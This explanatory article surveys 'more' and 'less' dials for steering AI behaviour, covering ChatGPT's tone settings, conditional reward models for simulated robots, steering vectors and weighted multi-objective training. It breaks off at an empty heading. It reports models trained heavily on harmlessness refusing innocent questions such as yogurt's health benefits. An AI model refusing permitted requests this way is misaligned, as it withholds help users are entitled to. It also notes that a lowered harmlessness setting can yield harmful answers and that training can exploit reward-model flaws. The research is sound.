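# Risks of letting users steer AI agents with "more" and "less" commands

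## What a comparative dial is and how one is built

A comparative dial is a control that lets a user ask an AI system for more or less of a named behaviour than it currently shows. Commands such as "be more cautious", "make it less formal" and "walk more softly" all use such a dial. The named behaviour is the dial's attribute. The dial's position, which can be a number or a phrase like "slightly more", is its setting.

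OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has four of these dials in a menu called Characteristics. They control warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, and each can be set to More, Default or Less, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date their launch to 19 December 2025. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) links them to an outcry earlier that year, when GPT-5 replaced the model GPT-4o and users found it less friendly. A month before the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced an experiment with dials for how concise, warm and scannable replies are. The current menu has no dial for concision.

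OpenAI presents these settings as a matter of style. It says users can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe", and The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reported the same assurance when the menu was new. OpenAI also says that switching between the ready-made personalities, which are offered beside the dials, does not affect the safety rules ChatGPT follows. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, tells readers to set all four dials to Less and explains that they "change the tone, not the accuracy". Komando means this as a warning that a blunt answer can be as wrong as a gushing one, but the advice assumes that the dials leave accuracy unchanged.

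OpenAI's own examples suggest that the warmth setting may change an answer's content as well as its tone. The help page illustrates each setting with a sample reply to the same request for job interview tips. With warmth at More, the reply recommends preparing a few strong stories, practising out loud and being curious about the team. With warmth at Less, it recommends researching the company, practising answers, preparing relevant examples and questions about the role, and checking the logistics. Only the Less reply mentions researching the company. One pair of short examples can't establish how the product behaves, but the entry for Less warmth also includes an instruction to keep the same length and completeness. That instruction would have little purpose if lowering the warmth never made answers shorter or less complete.

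### Relative commands, absolute commands and full descriptions

A relative command, such as "more cautious than now", gives a direction of change from the system's present behaviour. An absolute command, such as "caution 7 out of 10", picks a point on a scale and should mean the same thing whatever the system was doing before. A full description of the goal defines what counts as success, for instance with a formula that scores every possible behaviour.

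Absolute settings are also common. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) describes a box of physical sliders for a chatbot's personality, with five fixed levels each for traits such as vibrancy and neuroticism. ChatGPT has absolute settings for its actions. Since June 2026, users have been able to choose whether it always asks before using a connected app, asks before making changes, or asks only before important ones. "Always ask" means the same thing whatever the default is.

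The meaning of "more warmth" depends on the default, which changes over time. According to OpenAI's release notes, the default personality became more conversational on 22 January 2026, its tone became more measured on 10 February, and a new default model with fewer gratuitous emojis arrived on 5 May. Someone who chose More in December and left the setting alone was probably asking for something different by summer.

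Comparative commands are useful because people often know which way a behaviour should change without being able to specify the goal. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a simulated human body in a standard benchmark. The benchmark's designers wrote a careful formula that rewards, among other things, the right speed and economical use of force. A system trained on that formula runs at the right speed but looks unnatural, and few people could write down the formula for a natural gait. The owner of a household robot, however, can easily say that it should walk more softly and take smaller steps at night.

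A number would not help this owner much, since nobody knows in advance what a softness of 7 sounds like through a bedroom wall. With a relative command, the owner can listen, correct and listen again. In Guan and colleagues' simulated robot-control experiments, about ten corrections were typically enough. Companies also have a commercial reason to offer relative commands. VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said its research showed that many people prefer simple, guided control to a large number of settings.

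A relative command is convenient because the user doesn't have to say how far to go or what should stay the same. Users usually want everything else left alone, but the system has to infer that.

### Four ways to build a dial

The simplest dial consists of words in a prompt, the text that a language model receives as input. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) used commands such as "make this slightly more formal" and "much less formal". ChatGPT's menu probably works similarly. OpenAI in effect told The Decoder's readers that the controls likely extend custom instructions, which are standing written requests that a user can save. It also called its January change of default personality a "System Prompt Update"; a system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation. A dial made of words needs no training and works on any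 model that accepts text, but how far the behaviour moves depends on how the model interprets words like "slightly". *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) reports that using the same degree phrases for every attribute matched the intended intensities significantly worse than using phrases selected for the particular attribute and model.

A conditional reward model builds the dial into training. Developers train an ordinary reward model to score behaviour by showing people two replies, or two short clips of a robot, and asking which they prefer. From many such choices, the model learns to give the preferred kind of behaviour a higher score. Developers then train the system to earn high scores, or have it produce several candidates and keep the best one. This applies a single standard of good behaviour to everybody. A conditional reward model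 also takes the wanted setting as an input, so the standard changes with the dial. A gentle step, for example, scores well at a high softness setting and badly at a low one. Guan and colleagues built one version that takes a target score for every attribute. Another version takes a clip of the present behaviour and a request for more or less of one attribute, and rewards a small change in that attribute while the others stay the same. With either version, the user only has to say "more" or "less".

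Developers can also keep several separate rewards, multiply each by a weight and add up the results, with a dial that changes the weights. The benchmark formula for the simulated body is a sum of this kind, and its terms include speed and control force. Its designers fixed the weights, but a user who could change them would have a dial. Putting more weight on economical force would make training favour gentler movement, even at some loss of speed. The weight sets how much speed the system should give up for a little less force, not how gentle the movement will be. Doubling it need not double the effect, and the change will often worsen whatever the other rewards measure.

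A steering vector changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. To build a vector for concision, researchers run the model on prompts that bring out concision and on prompts that suppress it, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the vector, a direction in the space of activations. While the model writes, software can add this vector to its activations, multiplied by a number called the steering strength. A larger number should give more concision, and a negative one less. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built vectors this way for 67 behaviours in three models. Depending on the model, only 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change.

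When a steering vector works, it can feel like a real knob. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that personality traits strengthen steadily with steering strength. However, its plot omits every setting at which perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, rose by more than 50%. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed commercial systems do not have.

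Someone then has to check that the dial changed the intended attribute. Formulas can measure word count or reading level, and Chang and colleagues deliberately kept to such measures so that they would not mistake measurement errors for faults in the model. Warmth and caution have no agreed formula, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria. Ong and colleagues had a judge rate each output from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, a task impractical for human raters at that scale. A second judge from a different model family rescored a sample and agreed closely with the first. The two judges could still share a bias, and *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) lists mild bias as a drawback of using LLM judges.

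### What users assume when they turn one

A dial may change traits other than the one it is labeled with, and it may stop working as it is turned further, though people who use one tend to assume neither will happen.

Two behaviours are entangled when changing one systematically changes the other. In a bath with separate hot and cold taps, for example, opening the hot tap further makes the water warmer but also makes it come out faster. The extra flow is a side effect, a change that the user did not ask for. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which making a language model more concise also made it seem less expert. In *SAC*, Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found that changing the intensity of one personality trait also shifted closely related traits, in directions that make psychological sense. Chang and colleagues, who used plain requests to rewrite a text as their commands,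 found side effects even in strong models.

Some of these links are unavoidable, since a fifty-word answer cannot hold everything in a five-hundred-word one. Others come from the model, and a better dial might remove them. A short answer does not have to sound less expert, for example. Some linked changes are also acceptable, depending on the situation. An owner who wants a robot to walk quietly at night may not mind if it also walks more slowly, but someone waiting for it to bring medicine might.

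A dial may stop working beyond the examples behind it. Those examples cover a span of settings or behaviours called the trained range, and using the dial outside that range is extrapolation. A baker who has learned that bread browns faster at 220 °C than at 180 °C would still ruin a loaf at 400 °C. Steering vectors can fail similarly. Ong and colleagues found that excessive steering often produces degenerate text, in which the scores no longer reflect a meaningful change in behaviour, so they set a separate window of usable strengths for each vector. The limits of a dial made of words are harder to find because the relevant examples are scattered through the model's training data and nobody has marked the range they cover.

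Relative commands make it easy to go too far without meaning to. A user who asks six times for a little more caution never requests an extreme, and each step looks small from the one before. Typing "7 out of 10" would instead show the user how much of the scale remains. Ordinary conversation doesn't limit the number of steps, but ChatGPT's menu reduces the danger by allowing only one in each direction. OpenAI describes even the higher emoji setting as "slightly more".

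Even within its trained range, a dial can be miscalibrated, meaning that it moves the behaviour too far or not far enough in the direction the user wanted. For example, a user who asks for slightly less formal prose might get prose full of slang. Users can often correct this with another command, because they are already watching the behaviour they asked to change. Side effects are easier to overlook. A job applicant who asked ChatGPT for more warmth has no particular reason to check whether the new answer has dropped the advice to research the company.

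## Reward models that take a setting as input

In 2022, Guan and colleagues introduced "more" and "less" commands for agents, systems that act in a real or simulated world. Computer vision researchers had already built software that ranked photographs by how strongly they showed a named attribute. But some attributes, such as the softness of a walk, only show over time, so the team worked with clips, short recordings of how a simulated body or car moves.

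Reward models that take a setting as input are meant to save users the effort of ordinary preference learning. When a user picks the better of two clips, the choice doesn't show why they preferred it. Someone who wants a softer step may have to make hundreds of choices before the reward model separates softness from the other differences between the clips. The finished model then suits only that person and that purpose.

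In Guan and colleagues' method, developers label clips once, while they build the reward model. Anyone can then use the model to adjust the system's behaviour, so the labelling work is spread over every later user. In each round, the system shows a clip of its current behaviour, and the user either accepts it or asks for more or less of an attribute. If the user asks for a change, the system adjusts the reward's setting, finds behaviour that scores well under it, and shows a new clip.

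RBA stands for "relative behavioural attributes". The RBA-Global version takes target scores, and the RBA-Local version starts from a clip of the present behaviour.

### Scoring clips and rewarding closeness to a target

To build RBA-Global, developers first rank clips by one attribute at a time, for example from softest to hardest and then from longest step to shortest. A neural network learns to give each clip a score for each attribute, so that the scores reproduce the rankings. The training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If clip A has a softness score of a and clip B has a score of b, then:

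P(A is softer than B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and scores of 3 and 1 give 88%. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probabilities to the orderings the developers supplied. Ordinary preference learning uses the same formula, with "better" in place of "softer".

Only the difference between the scores matters in this formula, so scores of 13 and 11 would also give 88%. A softness score of 3 therefore only shows how soft a clip is compared with other clips, and has no physical meaning on its own. The network scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. The team kept the totals between −20 and 20 to keep training stable.

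Each clip now has a list of scores, and a setting is a list of the same kind. Guan and colleagues give the example of a household robot with a target of −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size, or (−1.5, 2.0). Suppose that one clip scores (−1.4, 1.8) and another scores (−1.0, 2.6). Their distances from the target are:

- √(0.1² + 0.2²) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22 for the clip at (−1.4, 1.8)
- √(0.5² + 0.6²) = √0.61 ≈ 0.78 for the clip at (−1.0, 2.6)

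The clip at (−1.4, 1.8) is nearer the target, so it counts as the better one for this setting. If the target were (−1.0, 2.5), the other clip would be better.

To create each comparison for training the reward model, software draws three clips at random, takes the scores of one as the target, and marks whichever of the other two has scores closer to it. If the distances are almost equal, it marks neither. Training again uses the Bradley-Terry formula, this time to teach the model to give the closer clip a higher total reward for that target. This stage needs no human labels, and 200 clips can form almost four million such comparisons.

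This design gives some protection against side effects, because a target includes a value for every attribute on the list. If the user asks for a softer walk, the software can change the softness target and leave the step-size target unchanged. A clip with longer steps then loses reward. But the distance weights all errors equally, so missing the softness target by 0.5 lowers the reward as much as missing the step-size target by 0.5, even if the user only mentioned softness.

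The distance also does not include anything that developers did not score. If they score only softness and step size, a robot that leans to one side to walk more softly gets no penalty for leaning.

### Turning "more" and "less" into a number

Users never see these scores. RBA-Global finds their target score by binary search, the way people guess a number from hints of "higher" or "lower". The search starts with the range between the lowest and highest scores in the collection of clips and shows the user an example of behaviour for the midpoint. If the user says "more", the search discards everything below the midpoint, and if the user says "less", everything above it.

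Suppose that softness scores run from −8 to 8 and the system starts at 0. The user says "more", which leaves the range from 0 to 8, and the system tries 4. The user says "less", which leaves 0 to 4, and the system tries 2. After four commands, the remaining range is a sixteenth of its original width, so a few commands can be enough.

As a result, the same command changes the target by very different amounts. The first "more" shifts it by a quarter of the full range, and a fifth command shifts it by only one sixty-fourth. That works well for someone who has a fixed goal and answers consistently. But a user who says "less" at 4 and later decides that 6 would have been better has to restart the search, because the search has already discarded everything above 4. The software can also try targets beyond the highest score in the data, but then it has no upper limit and can't keep halving the range.

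### Learning one small change at a time

RBA-Global needs a fixed list of attributes, because each one adds a number to the target. Guan and colleagues designed RBA-Local to avoid that limit. Its reward model handles one attribute at a time and favours the smallest noticeable change from the current clip.

Developers train the reward model on pairs of clips in which the second differs from the first by such a change. The model learns to score the second clip above bad answers that change the attribute too much, barely differ from the first clip, or change an attribute that the command did not mention.

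How well the model learns to leave other attributes alone depends on the bad answers in its training data. The team drew these at random from the collection. A random clip often differs from the good answer in obvious ways, so the model can learn to reject it without learning much about side effects. The model would learn more from near misses, such as a clip that softens the walk as requested but also shortens the steps slightly. Random sampling probably supplies few of these.

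RBA-Local is also harder to train. Almost any varied set of clips can train RBA-Global, but RBA-Local needs carefully chosen pairs, and people may disagree about what counts as the smallest noticeable change. It is also slower to reach a distant goal because it moves in small steps.

Both versions can take the attribute as either a position in a list or a phrase. A language model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, which the reward model receives as input. The team hoped this would eventually let one model cover a large vocabulary of attributes.

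### How well the dials worked

Guan and colleagues tested nine attributes in four simulated tasks:

- **Walking:** a two-legged robot, with dials for step size and softness
- **Lifting:** a robot arm, with dials for speed and instability
- **Changing lanes:** a car, with dials for sharpness of steering and distance to the following vehicle
- **Snake movement:** a virtual snake, with dials for the width of its bends, its compression and its speed

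For each task, the team randomly chose 20 targets absent from the collection of clips. A trial succeeded if the measured behaviour came close enough to the target, with a tolerance that divided each attribute into roughly five to ten levels. It failed if the system had not come that close after 500 commands. In a separate experiment, about 200 labelled clips were enough for RBA-Global to learn two attributes accurately, while RBA-Local needed about 200 pairs.

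They compared the dials with ordinary preference learning. To strengthen this baseline, they had it select behaviour from a large set of ready-made clips instead of retraining the system after every answer. Each cell below gives the share of the 20 targets reached, followed by the average number of commands or choices in successful trials.

| Version | Changing lanes | Lifting | Snake | Walking |
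|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBA-Global | 95%, 3.95 | 100%, 2.8 | 85%, 4.17 | 100%, 3.75 |
| RBA-Global, attribute as phrase | 100%, 3.05 | 100%, 2.5 | 80%, 6.38 | 95%, 3.78 |
| RBA-Local | 70%, 7.07 | 70%, 12.23 | 55%, 6.45 | 95%, 5.47 |
| RBA-Local, attribute as phrase | 90%, 5.78 | 80%, 10.75 | 60%, 4.17 | 90%, 5.16 |
| Ordinary preference learning | 100%, 162.3 | 60%, 159.5 | 5%, not given | 100%, 84.6 |

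RBA-Global reached 76 of the 80 targets, RBA-Local reached 58, and ordinary preference learning reached 53. RBA-Global's clearest advantage is that it needs less feedback. In lane changing and walking, ordinary preference learning reached every target but needed dozens or hundreds of choices, while RBA-Global needed about four commands. Each task had only 20 targets, so a single target changes the success rate by five percentage points, and the smaller gaps in success rate mean little.

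The command counts also exclude failures. In the snake task, RBA-Local with phrases appears as quick as RBA-Global, at 4.17 commands, but it reached only 12 targets, while RBA-Global reached 17.

The dials were much less reliable when Guan and colleagues repeated the test with a tolerance five to ten times finer. RBA-Global reached 53 of the 80 targets, RBA-Local 28, and ordinary preference learning 18. The team had expected a drop because the new tolerance was smaller than the smallest changes in RBA-Local's training pairs. The dials were good at reaching the right region of a scale but were often miscalibrated within it.

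The experiment has two other limits that matter for side effects. First, programs stood in for the users and judged behaviour by formulas. The formula for the walking robot's softness used its movement speed and the speed at which its feet landed, so a dial built from such labels may slow the robot down whenever someone asks for softness. Second, the team reported whether each trial eventually reached its target, but gave no separate figure for how much each command changed attributes the user had not asked to change.

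### Why the dials stuck near the extremes

Both versions failed more often when the target lay near an extreme, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one walking trial with RBA-Global, the search raised the step-size target from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps did not get longer. If the search was halving its range as usual, the highest target it could still try was about 18.73. Further requests for "more" could hardly change the setting, and the system got stuck.

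In lane changing, the system similarly failed to increase the car's distance to the following vehicle while the car was steering very gently, at 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. RBA-Local sometimes returned the clip it had started from. In one trial, the robot was taking very long steps, at 0.954 on a similar scale, and a command for more softness changed nothing.

To find out which of RBA-Global's two trained parts was responsible, Guan and colleagues plotted the attribute scores against direct measurements of the behaviour. The scores rose with the measurements, sometimes almost in a straight line, even near the extremes, so the scorer could still distinguish a long step from a very long one. They concluded that the reward model was mainly at fault because it failed to produce the behaviour that the target described.

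The team found this unsurprising because the scorer has to learn only one ordering of clips for each attribute, while the reward model has to learn a different ordering for every possible target. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on inspecting the scores. They did not build a better reward model to see whether the failures went away.

These targets were at the edge of the data but not beyond it, because the binary search started from the lowest and highest scores in the collection. A dial can therefore fail within its trained range. Some combinations of settings may also be rare even when each setting is common. A collection might contain many soft walks and many long steps but hardly any soft walks with long steps, the combination involved in the RBA-Local failure.

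### From simulated users to human labels

Two later projects from an overlapping group of researchers, most of them at Tianjin University, replaced the formulas with human judgement. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a platform for collecting several kinds of human feedback, including "attribute feedback". An annotator watches two clips and marks, for each attribute, which clip shows more of it or whether they are equal. For a two-legged walking robot, the attributes were speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and "humanness" (how much the movement resembles a person's).

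The training closely follows RBA-Global. A scorer uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn from the comparisons, and a conditional reward model learns to favour clips whose scores are closer to the target. The software rescales the scores so that targets run from 0 to 1. Yuan and colleagues also gave the target directly to the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, so that a user could change the setting while the robot was walking.

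In one test, the researchers changed the targets for speed and torso height every 200 steps, and the robot's measured behaviour followed the targets. Because both targets changed at the same moments, the test can't show whether changing the speed target alone would also have altered the height. They also asked five people to pick the most and least human-like of three clips with humanness set to 0.1, 0.6 and 1. All five picked the right clip as most human-like, and one picked the wrong clip as least human-like.

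The instructions to annotators link the stride and humanness dials. Annotators judge stride by the greatest distance between the robot's feet, but they also mark a clip as weaker in both stride and humanness if the robot falls, shakes or stands unsteadily. A robot lying on the floor with its legs far apart therefore scores low on both. This probably helps, since few people who ask for a longer stride want the robot to fall over. But the stride dial then partly controls stability, and a user who sees only the label would not know that.

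The other project, *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), criticised the original design because its reward model scores one moment at a time, although many attributes only show over a whole movement, and because the system needs further training whenever the user wants something new. *AlignDiff* instead uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a planned movement. The scorer then picks the plan closest to the user's target.

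Dong and colleagues tested whether people could see the difference between settings by setting an attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and asking people to put the three videos in order. With scorers trained on human labels, people sorted the diffusion model's videos correctly 85% of the time, compared with 25% for a conditional reward model. Dong and colleagues describe that reward model as an improved version of the 2022 design, but they built it themselves and trained it only on recorded movements, so the result does not measure how well Guan and colleagues' own system worked.

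The comparison still supports the earlier diagnosis. Both systems used the same attribute scorer, so the difference must have come from how they turned the scores into movement. Human labels also helped. When formulas generated the labels instead, people sorted the diffusion model's videos correctly 74% of the time. The diffusion model's drawback is that it produces plans slowly, because it refines each one step by step.

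AlignDiff lets a user mark which attributes matter and ignores the others when it measures the distance to the target. If the user sets only the speed, the torso may therefore rise or sink. RBA-Local's training penalises such changes to unmentioned attributes. AlignDiff's approach makes the requested speed easier to reach, but a user who wants the posture to stay the same has to say so.

### Recent dials for robots

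The 2022 design required developers to label the clips. Guan and colleagues tried to avoid this with software that searches for attributes automatically, but it grouped clips that looked alike without putting them in any meaningful order. In a 2023 summary of the work, Guan listed reducing this labelling effort as a goal for future research.

*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) needs labels for only the two extremes of a behaviour. It learns by imitating demonstrations and has no reward model. It places the demonstrations in a low-dimensional space where the distance between two points is proportional to the difference between the movements. A developer labels the gentlest and firmest examples. When a user asks for "a bit more pressure than before", a language model uses the current value and the two labelled extremes to choose a new value in that range.

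This method handles "a bit more", which the binary search could not because it accepted only a direction. It also keeps every setting within the range of the demonstrations. However, the system measures the overall difference between two movements, so if the firmer demonstrations were also slower, the dial could change speed along with pressure.

*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) turns words such as "faster" and "gentler" into a multiplier on the current value. The instructions to its language model limit the multiplier to between about one third and 3. This limit applies to each command separately, so repeated commands compound. Two requests for the largest increase would multiply the speed by about nine, unless another limit stopped this. Under binary search, by contrast, each repeated request has less effect than the last.

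Repetition causes a different problem in *CueLearner* (2025), which trains a network to predict the correction a human trainer would give. Software can then apply the predicted corrections repeatedly without asking the trainer. Each round moves the robot's actions further from those the trainer judged, so the predictions become less reliable. One remedy is to collect new feedback on the changed actions and retrain the network.

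All these systems still work with behaviours that appear in their demonstrations or instructions. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method that lets a user's correction change which features the reward includes. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance from the laptop to the reward, widen that feature to cover all electronics, and remove a feature it classifies as irrelevant, such as distance from a bowl. Removing a feature could cause a side effect if the user did care about the bowl. The correction determines only which features count, and the robot learns their weights from demonstrations.

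## Dials that shift the weights between several rewards

A dial can change the weights on several rewards, such as helpfulness, brevity and safety, instead of setting a target for every attribute as RBA-Global does. Developers train one language model on many sets of weights so that it learns to answer differently for each. A user who asks for briefer answers then shifts weight towards brevity.

### The weighted sum and its optimum

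In each training step, software draws a set of weights, gives them to the model with a prompt, and has the reward models score the answer. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use the standard objective, which for three rewards is to maximise:

average of (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The r's are the scores and the w's are the weights, which cannot be negative and must sum to one. π is the set of probabilities the trained model gives to possible answers, and π₀ is the same for the original model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. Without this penalty, training can produce strange answers that exploit flaws in the reward models.

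The probabilities that maximise this objective have a simple form:

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp[(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃) / β] / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its weighted reward. Z is a constant that makes the resulting probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a model gives a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time before any rewards are applied. The long answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for brevity, the short one scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for brevity, and β is 1. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on brevity, the model gives the short answer 18% of the time. Swapping the weights raises that to 43%. If β were 0.5, the same swap would raise it from 17% to 69%.

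A weight of 0.7 has no fixed meaning for the user, because its effect depends on the penalty and on the scale of the rewards. Under the formula, an answer the original model would never give keeps a probability of zero, so an ideal dial of this kind only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

### Why turning one dial moves the others

If three reward weights, including those for brevity and safety, must sum to one and start at 1/3 each, raising brevity to 0.6 leaves 0.4 for the other two. If they share it equally, each falls to 0.2, so a user who only asked for shorter answers has also cut the weight on safety by 40%.

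Developers could drop the rule that weights sum to one. They could then raise brevity to 1 without cutting helpfulness and safety, which would stay at 1/3. But brevity would still count three times as much as safety, as it does with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The only difference in the formula is a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, as if β had fallen by 40%. Safety keeps its strength relative to the original model's habits but still counts for less relative to brevity.

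Dropping the rule also does nothing about a second link, which comes from correlations between the rewards. The formula for the optimum gives the size of this link. If the weight on brevity rises slightly and the other weights stay fixed, the average safety score changes at a rate of:

covariance of the brevity and safety scores / β

The covariance is positive if the model's shorter answers tend to be safer than its longer ones, and negative if they tend to be less safe. Rewarding brevity therefore also increases safety in the first case and reduces it in the second, apart from any effect of changing the weight on safety.

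In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured such links before training. When they scored a model's answers, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.98 with correctness, 0.91 with coherence and only 0.10 with complexity, where 1 would be a perfect match. Helpfulness conflicted much more with concision. When people had rated two answers to the same prompt, the more helpful answer was less concise in 77% of pairs.

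These measurements predicted what happened when Tsoi and Dönmez trained a separate model for each weighting. With 10% of the weight on helpfulness and 90% on correctness, the helpfulness score still rose from 0.62 to 0.70. In the main setup, no weighting improved both helpfulness and concision. They conclude that a dial between helpfulness and correctness would offer users a false choice, since one model can serve both.

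The predictions failed on a second dataset, which GPT-4 had rated. Helpfulness correlated strongly with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, yet training lowered the scores for all three at every weighting. The trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, averaging about 970 words for some models. When the researchers changed the text-generation settings to block repetition, the answers shrank by more than half and the scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The original settings may therefore have caused much of the apparent conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that changing a weight does adjust a model's behavior but doesn't guarantee a particular result.

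Reward models can also introduce links between traits. Lee and colleagues used a humour classifier that scores brief, casual replies above long explanations, so their humour dial also shortens answers. Their harmlessness reward model gave high scores to refusals, even for innocent questions. On one dataset, models with a high harmlessness weight refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" A different harmlessness reward model, which they had not used in training, penalised the same refusals.

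When two rewards hardly conflict, the dial may do almost nothing. Lee and colleagues found that one pair of summarisation rewards agreed on which of two summaries was better 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the trained model wrote nearly identical summaries at every setting. Their helpfulness and harmlessness reward models conflicted more, agreeing only 26% of the time.

### From one model per setting to one model for all

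The most direct way to offer several settings is to train a separate model for each. In 2023 and 2024, researchers developed designs that need less training. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed training one model per reward, then averaging the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in proportion to the weight on each reward. Three models can then cover any weighting of three rewards.

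Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, kept the separate models and mixed their predictions instead. At each step, their software takes the probability each model gives a candidate word, raises it to the power of that model's weight, and multiplies the results. This works because, by the formula for the optimum, a model trained on one reward gives each answer its original probability times exp(r/β), up to a constant. Raising these probabilities to the powers w₁, w₂ and w₃ and multiplying them gives the original probability times exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃)/β), again up to a constant, which is the optimum for the mixture.

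When predictions are mixed, the weights must sum to one, or the original probability would be raised to the wrong power. Weights can be negative, so a user could set 1.5 and −0.5 to push against the second reward. Averaging parameters has no comparable guarantee of reaching the optimum. In a test with three equally weighted rewards, Shi and colleagues obtained 12.8% more reward by mixing predictions than by averaging parameters. But mixing predictions requires running every model for every word, and choosing one word at a time only approximates the best complete answer.

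Neither design involves training the model on the settings in between. In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) instead trained a single model across many weightings. The reward weights determine how several trained versions of some of the model's parameters are mixed. On two summarisation datasets, this method gave better trade-offs than earlier ones.

Tsoi and Dönmez compared averaged models with models trained directly at the same weights. Averaging the two nearest models came closer overall to the directly trained model (a mean gap of 1.14 on their combined scores for helpfulness and harmlessness) than using only the nearest one (1.69). But at a helpfulness weight of 0.9, the averaged model's helpfulness score was far from the directly trained model's. They recommend direct training when the exact behaviour at a setting matters.

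### Putting the weights in the prompt or the parameters

The simplest way to do this with a single model is to write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Without special training, this gives little control. *MATO* (2026) reports that models prompted this way scored well overall, but that changing the weights did not produce an even spread of trade-offs.

Training on such prompts helps, and the benefit can carry over to other rewards. Lee and colleagues trained a model on harmlessness and helpfulness, then prompted it for humour and helpfulness, and also tried the reverse. In these tests, the trained models covered four to five times the range of an untrained model given the same prompts.

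Lee and colleagues asked their trained model which animals one can hunt for fun. With full weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With full weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) used the weights to adjust the model's parameters instead. For each reward, they added an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to the model. Each reward's weight sets how strongly its adapter acts and how much the reward counts in training. The table shows how far the average scores of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model, moved across eleven settings.

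| Training method | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights change adapters and rewards | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Weights change adapters only | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Weights change rewards only | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Weights written in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The two changes work much better together because each mixture of adapters then learns from the reward it is meant to increase. The dial was also more predictable with adapters. Raising a reward's weight lowered its average score only once, compared with five times for the prompt version.

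These are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single request can differ. When Karouzos and Aletras asked for popular manipulation techniques in marketing, the harmlessness scores were 10.6 with no weight on helpfulness, 5.8 with half weight and 7.8 with full weight. The scorer rated the answer from the middle setting as the most harmful.

A wide range can also include settings that few people would want. In another test, Qwen3.6-27B solved maths problems while following instructions about format, length or wording. Moving all the weight from accuracy to instructions raised compliance from 75% to 98% but cut accuracy from 95% to 47%. The accuracy score counted only answers inside the required tags, so some of this drop may have come from formatting errors. Still, someone who asked for stricter formatting would probably not expect to lose half the usable answers.

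It is unclear whether reward weights work better when fed into the model's parameters or put in the prompt. Karouzos and Aletras found that parameters worked clearly better, but Lee and colleagues' prompt-based model beat a design that fed weights into the parameters. The two teams used different base models and did not test each other's methods. They also chose their training weightings differently, which can have a large effect.

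### Which weightings to train on

A model trained on randomly drawn weightings can do well on average and still perform badly on some of them. Suppose a tenth of the weightings are hard to satisfy. A change that raises the reward by 1 on the other nine tenths and lowers it by 1 on the hard tenth improves the average by 0.8, so training favours it even though users with unusual preferences get a worse model.

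Lee and colleagues found that which weightings are hard for a model depends on the rewards being combined. Of the three fixed ways of drawing weights they tested, drawing mostly balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, where the model covered only a narrow range of trade-offs. Drawing more weights near the extremes restored the range.

In each round of training, software therefore draws some weightings, scores the model's answers, and makes the weightings on which the model performed poorly more likely in the next draw. The resulting model earned a weighted reward of 0.76 at its worst setting, compared with 0.29 for averaged parameters. Training took about 9 hours on one graphics processor, while training eleven separate models took 102 hours. These results come from Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and larger current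 models may perform poorly at different settings.

Even a well-trained dial may include settings that users should not have. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could lower the harmlessness weight to get more harmful answers, and recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where needed.

### A dial for rare failures

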